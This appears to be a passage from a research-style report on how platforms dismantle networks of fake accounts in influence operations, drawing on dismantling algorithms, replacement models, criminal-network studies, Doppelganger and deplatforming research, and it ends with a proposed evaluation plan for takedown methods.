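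Ghavasieh and colleagues note that a niche post on Twitter soon scrolls out of sight. Their short-time results are therefore the most relevant here, and they are also the more favorable ones for methods based on position. The study is a good reason to measure reach directly, but it doesn't show that dismantling a repost network is useless.

### A stress test for a takedown set

An analyst can adapt these experiments to find out how much a proposed set depends on the map being right:

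1. Run the algorithm several times with different random tie-breaks, to see how much the set varies when the map stays the same.
2. Hide 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the links at random. Recompute the set each time and apply it to the full map. Then do the same with accounts.
3. Return to the full map, add the same shares of new links at random, and apply the original set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with errors that a real investigation might make. For example, add links between hubs or between accounts that log in from the same devices, hide the quietest accounts or everyone who posts in one language, and add an unseen relay.
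5. Run each random setting at least 100 times. Record how many of the original accounts stay in the set, how large the set becomes, and the size of the largest component in the median run and in the worst 5% of runs.

Adding three random links to the 34-account network, an increase of 9%, affects the two removal sets very differently. If the platform removes only the relay, it misses its target of one third in 97% of cases, because a single link between two groups is enough to join them. If it removes the three hubs, it misses its target of 10% in only 2% of cases, because all three new links would have to join the same four accounts.

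The analyst should decide what to do about each possible result before running the test. The 5% limits below are a matter of judgment, since none of these studies involved takedowns.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The sets differ, but nearly all of them meet the target on the full map | Keep the original set, since several sets work equally well |
| With 10% more links, the original set misses the target in over 5% of runs | Remove every confirmed operation account |
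| Evidence shows that one operator or program instructs the accounts | Remove every confirmed operation account, whatever the test finds |
| Hiding 10% of links drops over 5% of the accounts from the suspected network | Stop, and look for independent evidence that the accounts belong to the operation |

The last result matters most for real users because it means the case against some accounts depends on a few links that may be wrong, so removing more accounts would only add to the mistakes.

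### What other companies can add

No platform can fill all of these gaps by itself. In its March report, Meta says its efforts are "limited by our visibility into the problem" on its own services, and describes exchanging leads with other companies. Meta investigated a network that it attributes to the Pakistani military's public relations wing after receiving information from another company. It also told OpenAI about a Russian network of 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages aimed at sub-Saharan Africa. OpenAI investigated, found activity from the same network and removed it.

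Such leads are most useful for finding undetected accounts and activity on other platforms. If the results from criminal networks also hold for networks of fake accounts, a lead that reveals a missing fifth of an operation's accounts would help more than one that corrects a fifth of its links.

But a lead contains much less information than a shared map. Each company investigates its own service, so a dismantling algorithm would still cover one platform at a time. Meta also publishes technical indicators from the networks it removes and gives vetted researchers access to the networks' public posts. Companies exchange information more regularly on child safety, where members of the Lantern program share signals about accounts and behavior that break their rules. A similar program for influence operations would need safeguards, because one company's mistake could lead several platforms to remove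 a real person's accounts. Meta says it investigates independently before acting on outside leads, which should catch some of these errors.

AI developers may be able to see part of the outside control. If one customer asks a model to write posts for 50 personas, the developer has a record connecting all 50, even if they never interact on any platform. The developer can share that record with the platforms. However, it has no such record when the operator runs a downloaded model, as in the agent campaigns reported in September 2026.

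In those cases the operator may be beyond the reach of any company. Meta argues that stopping influence operations at their source requires governments, which can investigate and prosecute the people responsible. But prosecution is a weak threat to operators who work for a state that protects them.

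## What happens after the accounts are removed

The calculations so far describe the network only immediately after removal. Removing the three hubs of the 34-account network leaves 31 accounts with no links to one another, which meets a removal target of 10%. But the operator can open a new account that afternoon and have the 30 followers follow it. The largest component then has 31 accounts, nearly as many as before the takedown.

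Most dismantling algorithms assume that the network changes only through the removals. According to *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability of the Brazilian Federal Police criminal intelligence network*, this assumption is reasonable if the police can strike again before a characteristic time, τ, has passed, which is how long a criminal network takes to settle into a new form after an attack.

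Drug traffickers may need months to find new partners they trust, but a program that controls fake accounts may need only minutes to relink them. A platform that takes a week to work through a removal list may therefore be using an outdated map of the network for most of that week. Even if the platform removes the whole set at once, the map is reliable only until the operator reacts.

### Replacement, relinking and changes of tactic

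Operators can replace the accounts they lost, create new links among the accounts they still have, or switch to a tactic that depends less on those accounts.

Relinking is the easiest response, because joining c separate pieces takes only c − 1 new links. When the platform removes the relay, three groups of 11 remain, and two new follows reconnect all 33 accounts. When it removes the three hubs, 31 isolated accounts remain, and reconnecting them takes 30 new links. A program can add those links quickly, though the work would be tedious for a person logging in to one account after another.

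This gives full removal an advantage that a static map doesn't show. Suppose an operation has 1,000 accounts and the platform's target is to leave no connected component larger than 10% of that, or 100 accounts. The platform might remove a dismantling set of 107 accounts and leave 893 in separate pieces. If two of those pieces have 60 accounts each, a single new link between them creates a component of 120 and puts the network over the target again within minutes. If the platform removes all 1,000 accounts, an operator who adds 50 a day can't exceed 100 until the third day.

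Automation speeds up replacement as well as relinking, since agents like those reported in September 2026 can open and fill new accounts themselves. The remaining delays come mostly from outside the operation, such as from a platform's checks on new accounts and the time real people take to notice and follow them.

### A simple model of replacement

Suppose the operator adds 50 accounts every day, and every day the platform finds and removes 20% of the accounts then standing. If nₜ is the number of accounts after the additions on day t, then

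nₜ₊₁ = 0.8 × nₜ + 50.

At 250 accounts, the platform removes 50 and the operator adds 50, so the number stops changing. More generally, if the operator adds a accounts a day and the platform removes a share r, the network settles at a/r accounts. It does so whatever its starting size:

| Day | Starting with 1,000 accounts | Starting with none, after a full takedown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
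| 3 | 634 | 122 |
| 10 | 331 | 223 |
| 30 | 251 | 250 |

A full takedown greatly reduces the network for a few days but has almost no effect after a month. To shrink the network permanently, the platform has to remove accounts faster or slow the creation of new ones. Removing 40% of accounts a day instead of 20% halves the settled size to 125 accounts. Making accounts harder to open, so that the operator can create only 25 a day, has the same effect.

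The formula doesn't include centrality, so the network still settles at 250 accounts if the platform removes the 20% with the highest Collective Influence (CI) scores each day. If choosing those accounts takes so much of the investigators' time that they remove only 10% a day, the network settles at 500.

The model assumes that removals increase with the size of the network, which favors the platform. A team that can review only 40 accounts a day removes 40 whether the network has 200 accounts or 20,000, so if the operator adds 50 a day, the network grows by 10 a day indefinitely. The model also assumes that the operator never runs out of money or gives up, which makes the platform's task look harder than it may be.

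### When key accounts are slow to replace

The model treats all accounts as interchangeable, which suits automated commenters much better than an account with a real audience. Suppose an account needs 30 days to build up a history and some followers before it is of any use. The choice of accounts now matters a great deal, even though the total stays at 250:

| Accounts removed each day | Accounts standing | Accounts at least 30 days old |
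|---|---|---|
| The 50 oldest | 250 | 0 |
| 50 at random | 250 | Fewer than 1 on average |
| The 50 newest | 250 | 200 |

The bottom row shows what happens when a detector catches only crude new accounts. The platform can report 50 removals a day while 200 established accounts stay active. Well-connected accounts are often older, since links take time to build, so removing the most central accounts may come closer to the top row, in which case the removals do gain the platform time.

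Real followers probably take the longest to replace. The Iranian campaign that The New York Times described gathered nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of 2026. A replacement growing at the same pace would need about six months to reach that number, whereas a new account can take over a commenter's work the same day.

But the operator can do some of the waiting in advance by stockpiling accounts. Meta disabled about 575,000 mass-produced Facebook accounts, which were mostly dormant and created mainly in Pakistan. It believes they were kept for later use, so that they would already be aged when needed. Meta classed the network as fraud, and nothing connects it to an influence operation. But it shows that automated account creation can supply accounts on this scale, and 575,000 would last an operator using 50 a day more than 31 years.

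Influence operations also keep accounts in reserve. According to Meta, the operators of an Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan created spare accounts to help their media brands survive enforcement. Before Hungary's election, a Russian network activated dormant Pages, some of which it had set up months earlier to post ordinary news, and renamed them all at once. Until a reserve account contacts someone, it has no links for a dismantling algorithm to use. Evidence such as registration details is more useful here and helped Meta find the dormant accounts.

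### Experiments in which networks recover

A few researchers have tested dismantling on networks that repair themselves. Engsig, Tejedor and colleagues (2023), in *DomiRank Centrality*, compared the usual rankings with one that favors accounts whose neighbors have few other good connections. With the simplest settings, an account's DomiRank score is

Γᵢ = σ × Σ (1 − Γⱼ),

where the sum runs over the neighbors j of account i, and σ controls how strongly neighbors compete. An account scores highly when its neighbors score poorly, so two linked accounts seldom both rank near the top.

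With σ = 0.2, each hub in the 34-account network scores 3.5, each follower −0.5 and the relay −1.5, so DomiRank ranks the three hubs first for removal and the relay last. Betweenness ranks the relay first because it lies on the shortest paths between 363 pairs of accounts, while each hub lies on those between 275. Removing the relay splits the network with one removal instead of three, but reconnecting the remaining accounts then takes only two new links, compared with 30 after the hubs are removed.

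Engsig and colleagues ran both methods on four types of synthetic network with 500 nodes each. When removed nodes could not return, removing nodes by betweenness, recalculated after every removal, shrank the largest component fastest by a wide margin. They then added a 25% probability at each step that a removed node would return, starting with those removed earliest.

When removed nodes could return, DomiRank did about as well as recalculated betweenness on three of the four network types, even though DomiRank was computed only once, before the attack began. The exception was the random geometric graph, in which nodes link to others nearby. On all four types, more nodes had to return after a DomiRank attack before the largest component regained a given size. Raising σ slowed the recovery further. The damage from DomiRank also lasted longer than the damage from CI.

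Recalculating DomiRank after each removal made it less effective. The method depends on removing several accounts that together keep a neighborhood connected, and constant recalculation changes the targets before the attacker has removed them all. A platform that recomputes its removal list every hour could have the same problem.

Recovery in this experiment was slow: on average, at most one node returned for every four removed, and the attacker always won eventually. Engsig and colleagues also chose the best σ for each network by trying many values. A platform could do this on its map of the network, but not on accounts missing from the map. PageRank beat DomiRank on the one large social network they tested, in a test without recovery.

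Kumar, Kumari and Mishra (2025), in *Novel Rewiring Mechanism for Restoration of the Fragmented Social Networks after Attacks*, studied how a defender can relink a network after an attack. One of their networks linked 1,133 people at a Spanish university who had emailed one another. The researchers deleted links until this network split into nine pieces, then reconnected it by moving or adding one link at a time. Each time, they joined the best-connected person in the largest piece to the best-connected person in another.

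Three of these changes brought the largest component back to about 80% of the network. Once everyone was reconnected, the network had about 2,200 links, less than half the original number. It was easier to repair than a network after a takedown, because Kumar and colleagues removed only links, while a takedown removes accounts. It had also split into only nine pieces. A network broken into hundreds of small groups needs hundreds of new links to reconnect, which is the main argument for the more thorough damage that DomiRank causes.

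### Criminal networks that adapt

The best-known warning about the static assumption comes from a study of Dutch cannabis growers. Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) reconstructed a criminal network from police intelligence and arrest records from 2008 to 2012, then kept only the people involved in growing cannabis. According to Public Safety Canada's *Organized Crime* (2016), they then simulated five ways of disrupting the network. Two targeted people in influential positions, two targeted people with valuable roles or skills, and one targeted people at random. After each disruption, the network recovered under one of three rules.

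None of the five strategies disrupted the network effectively, and in some cases it became more efficient. Duijn and colleagues suggest that the original network was inefficient and that its members had no reason to change it until the removals forced them to reorganize. They also found that newly formed networks were easier to disrupt than established ones. They expected repeated pressure to work over a longer period, because criminals who have to look for replacements become more visible to the police.

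*The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025), a newer Dutch study, reaches a similar conclusion with a richer model. It uses police intelligence from 2006 to 2023. Its simulated criminals repeatedly decide whether to commit crimes and whom to work with, weighing the benefits of combining different roles against the risks. Arresting the people with the highest betweenness was among the most effective interventions and at first reduced both crime and the number of links, but the effect then faded.

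Some interventions left the network with more criminal activity but fewer visible links, an effect that van Elteren and colleagues call "criminal opacity amplification". They cite Operation Venetic in 2020 as a real example of rapid recovery. It led to more than 800 arrests, but Dutch authorities were making huge drug seizures in Rotterdam only months later.

One of the researchers, Mike Lees, extends the lesson to misinformation networks in the University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025). The comparison holds in part, because both kinds of network have someone who wants the work to continue and both can reorganize after losing a central member. But an arrest removes a person with skills and contacts from the network, while suspending a fake account leaves the operator free, with the same knowledge and software. In this respect, the studies of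 criminal networks probably understate how quickly a fake-account network can recover.

The gains in efficiency are less likely to carry over to fake accounts. In the cannabis network, the survivors had to find one another and may have found better partners. Accounts under common control don't need to search, and their operator could have arranged them more efficiently at any time. The comparison works better for the people behind an operation. Meta says, for example, that one contractor worked for both Doppelganger and another Russian network. An operation that loses a contractor has to find someone else who can do the job and keep quiet about it.

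The finding about visibility may also carry over. If 30 accounts follow the same new account within an hour of a takedown, investigators have a new reason to connect those accounts. A platform should therefore watch an operation's known audience and remaining contacts most closely in the first days after a removal.

Another simulation raises doubts about concentrating on central accounts. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, modeled a darknet drug market using 16,847 exchanges between 7,295 users. Removing structurally important users worked when the attack was large. When the attack affected only a small part of the market, removing many weakly connected users or flooding the market with misleading signals deterred more purchases. Automated commenters, unlike human buyers, can't lose confidence and leave, so the result is more relevant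 to services that sell fake engagement, whose paying customers might.

### Doppelganger and the 2022 midterm networks

Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta has been removing since 2022, is the best-documented case of an operation that keeps returning. By late 2024 it had shifted to running crude political ads in high volume, without trying to build an audience. Meta's systems typically blocked the ads before anyone saw them.

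In late January 2026 the activity suddenly stopped. It resumed in March with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election, so anyone who had measured success in February would have wrongly concluded that the operation was over. In late May the campaign returned to France and Germany but left out Israel, one of its earlier targets. Meta doesn't explain the pause, so we can't attribute it to a takedown.

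The organizations behind Doppelganger had meanwhile started several smaller campaigns with different methods. One, with 25 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages and 13 Instagram accounts, backed a party in Armenia's parliamentary election. Its Pages and Instagram accounts had about 9,600 and 10,400 followers, respectively. Another campaign ran slanted opinion surveys in Moldova and elsewhere, then advertised the results as reliable statistics. It also placed favorable articles about a Russian official on American news sites that publish for a fee, and these articles stay up when a platform removes the fake accounts.

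Meta concludes from its wider experience that "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." It also argues that constant pressure lowers the quality of Doppelganger's campaigns and reduces their reach. The first claim fits the evidence better. The original campaign built no audience, while the Armenian offshoot had thousands of followers, although some may have been fake. Without figures for how many people saw each campaign, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the pressure reduced total reach or pushed the operators toward something that worked better.

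Other operations had little reach to lose. On October 26, 2022, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections and whose accounts it had removed. Three were linked to China and three to Iran. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) recounts that the networks had produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) had received no likes. The most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements.

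A tweet without likes may still have had readers, but reporting that the takedown eliminated 700,000 tweets would greatly overstate its effect. The same data could also make a small removal set look more effective than it was. If a few accounts received most of the likes, removing them would eliminate most of the engagement, even if there had been very little. Any evaluation therefore needs to report how many people the operation reached before the takedown, along with the percentage change.

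### Removals of real people

The strongest studies of what happens after a removal involve real people, both as owners of the removed accounts and as their audience. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation, including those of many prominent activists and followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. Stefan McCabe, David Lazer and colleagues measured the effect on about 550,000 American users, whom they had matched to voter records to confirm that they were real people.

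*Study shows banning false information traffickers online can improve public discourse* (2024), a summary from the University of California, Riverside, reports that the number of "supersharers" (the top 0.1% of misinformation sharers) in the panel fell by more than half, from about 600. The number of QAnon sharers fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks. Users who had followed the removed accounts but stayed on Twitter also shared less misinformation, so the effect went beyond the loss of the removed accounts' own posts.

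It is uncertain how much of this the removals caused, because the Capitol attack and the news coverage of it changed what people posted at the same time. Miller and Hendrix (2024) note in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* that the researchers couldn't reliably determine the size of the effect. They also quote Manoel Ribeiro, a researcher not involved in the study, who warned that more sharing on other platforms might have offset the decline on Twitter.

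*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) compares 762 of the Twitter users who had answered a survey before the removals with Reddit accounts that had shared news with a similar political slant during 2020. Right after the removals, the Twitter users shared more extreme news sources and moved further apart politically. The average shift was comparable to switching from The Washington Post to HuffPost.

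Within a few weeks, extremity had returned to its earlier level, and it kept falling. The matched Reddit accounts didn't follow this pattern. Anyone who stopped measuring after a week would have concluded that the removals backfired. The researchers also found little sign of migration, since the number of accounts that shared links to Gab, BitChute or Parler rose only from 16 to 23. They caution against treating the results as strictly causal.

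The closest real test of removing an organization's core took place on Facebook. In *Disrupting hate* (2023), Thomas and Wahedi, who both worked at Meta, studied six occasions when the company removed several hundred core members of a hate organization at once. They sampled 26,359 people from the organizations' audiences, meaning people who had interacted with the removed members or seen more than four of their posts in the previous month.

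The removals happened at different times, depending on when investigators finished collecting evidence, so the researchers could compare audiences of organizations Facebook had just disrupted with audiences of organizations it had not yet reached. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of events that influence all the audiences equally, provided the audiences would have followed similar trends without the removals.

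After a removal, the average audience member saw roughly 10% fewer hateful posts per day, a drop of nearly half a post from an average of 4.9. Hateful content from everyone else also fell, so the missing posts of the removed members explain only part of the drop. Audience members also interacted less with one another.

At first, the people who had seen the most of the organization's content reacted by viewing and posting more hateful material and interacting more with the rest of the audience. When the comparison covered 73 days instead of 44, they too were viewing and posting less of this material.

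Thomas and Wahedi argue that removing all the leaders together makes it harder for them to regroup, because no remaining account can help returning members find one another. This agrees with the relinking calculation for fake accounts. But they didn't compare this approach with removing leaders gradually, and Facebook chose the accounts on evidence of membership, not with a dismantling algorithm. The study supports removing a whole identified core, but it provides little evidence on whether removing a smaller, mathematically chosen part of it would have worked as well.

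Some of the effect may also depend on the leaders being real people, because a leader's personal reputation is hard to rebuild under a new name. An invented persona with few loyal followers has much less reputation to rebuild.

### A plan for testing takedown sets

Nobody has published a test of whether removing a dismantling set reduces an operation's reach for longer than removing the same number of accounts chosen another way. Researchers could run much of that test using past takedowns.

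In *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation*, Requião da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues (2020) provide a precedent by comparing actual arrests with several strategies for dismantling a network. They mapped a child abuse forum on the dark web that the Brazilian Federal Police raided between 2014 and 2016. Fully breaking up the core of users who shared relevant material would have required targeting about 60% of them. The arrests had about the same effect on the network as removing users at random.

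A platform could do something similar with its own records. Outside researchers could use the datasets that Twitter released until 2022, although these contain no record of who saw each post and predate operations run by language models. The test would have five steps:

1. **Go back to a date before the takedown.** Build the map only from posts, links and evidence available by then. Choose the similarity cutoff, CI's distance L and any other settings on older operations, so that knowledge of the outcome can't influence them.
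2. **Draw up competing removal lists.** Use CI, CoreHD, recounted degree, a ranking by audience size, at least 100 random selections and full removal. Every list should contain only accounts that the platform could have confirmed as part of the operation by that date.
3. **Give every method the same budget.** Count investigators' hours, appeals and the harm to any real users removed by mistake.
4. **Move forward one day at a time.** Delete what the removed accounts posted after the chosen date, along with all reposts of it, and count the real users who would still have seen the operation's posts from another account.
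5. **Add recovery.** Repeat the test with 0, 10 and 50 replacement accounts a day, and let the surviving accounts form new links after an hour, a day or a week.

The third step matters because full removal may take little more time than partial removal. Suppose investigators need 40 hours to build the case against an operation and three minutes to remove each account. Removing 50 accounts takes 42.5 hours in total, and removing all 1,000 takes 90. Removing only the small set saves 47.5 hours, and the choice depends on whether investigators could use those hours for something better than removing the other 950 accounts, such as finding undetected ones.

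The fifth step is necessary because old data can't show how an operator would have reacted to a takedown that never happened. The replacement rates are assumptions, and the platform should check them against operations that did return. A method that performs best only when no accounts are replaced isn't ready for use against an operation that automates account creation.

The platform should set its standards before seeing any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick whichever measure makes the takedown look successful. The limits in this table are examples, and a platform might reasonably choose others:

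| Measure | Definition | Counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Real users who saw the operation's posts in the 28 days after removal | No clear improvement on recounted degree at equal cost |
| Return rate | New accounts tied to the same operator within 30 days, per 100 removed | More than 50 |
| Days until reconnection | Days until the largest component, including replacements, again exceeds the removal target | Fewer than 7 in the median operation |
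| Mistakes | Share of removed accounts that belong to real users | More than 1% |

"Clear improvement" also needs a numerical threshold. Each operation should count as one comparison, because even thousands of accounts in one campaign show how only one operator behaved. Di Marco and colleagues examined 19 state-backed networks. With that many operations, a method no better than degree would win at least 14 comparisons by luck only about 3% of the time. Fourteen wins would therefore be a reasonable minimum, whereas ten or eleven would be about what we'd expect from chance.

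A low return rate may mean that the operator gave up, or that the replacement accounts escaped detection. Investigators should search with the same effort after every takedown and recheck the rate after six months, when they may have found accounts they first missed.

A method that passes the replay still needs a live trial, which the platform can run without leaving confirmed fake accounts online indefinitely. Like Thomas and Wahedi, it could use differences in timing, randomly choosing which confirmed operations to remove this week and which to remove next week. It could also assign some operations to immediate full removal and others to removal in two stages, starting with the dismantling set and removing the rest a few days later. Between the two stages, the platform could see whether the remaining accounts reconnect and how many real users they still reach. It should exclude operations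 from the trial and remove them at once if they have large audiences or an election is close.
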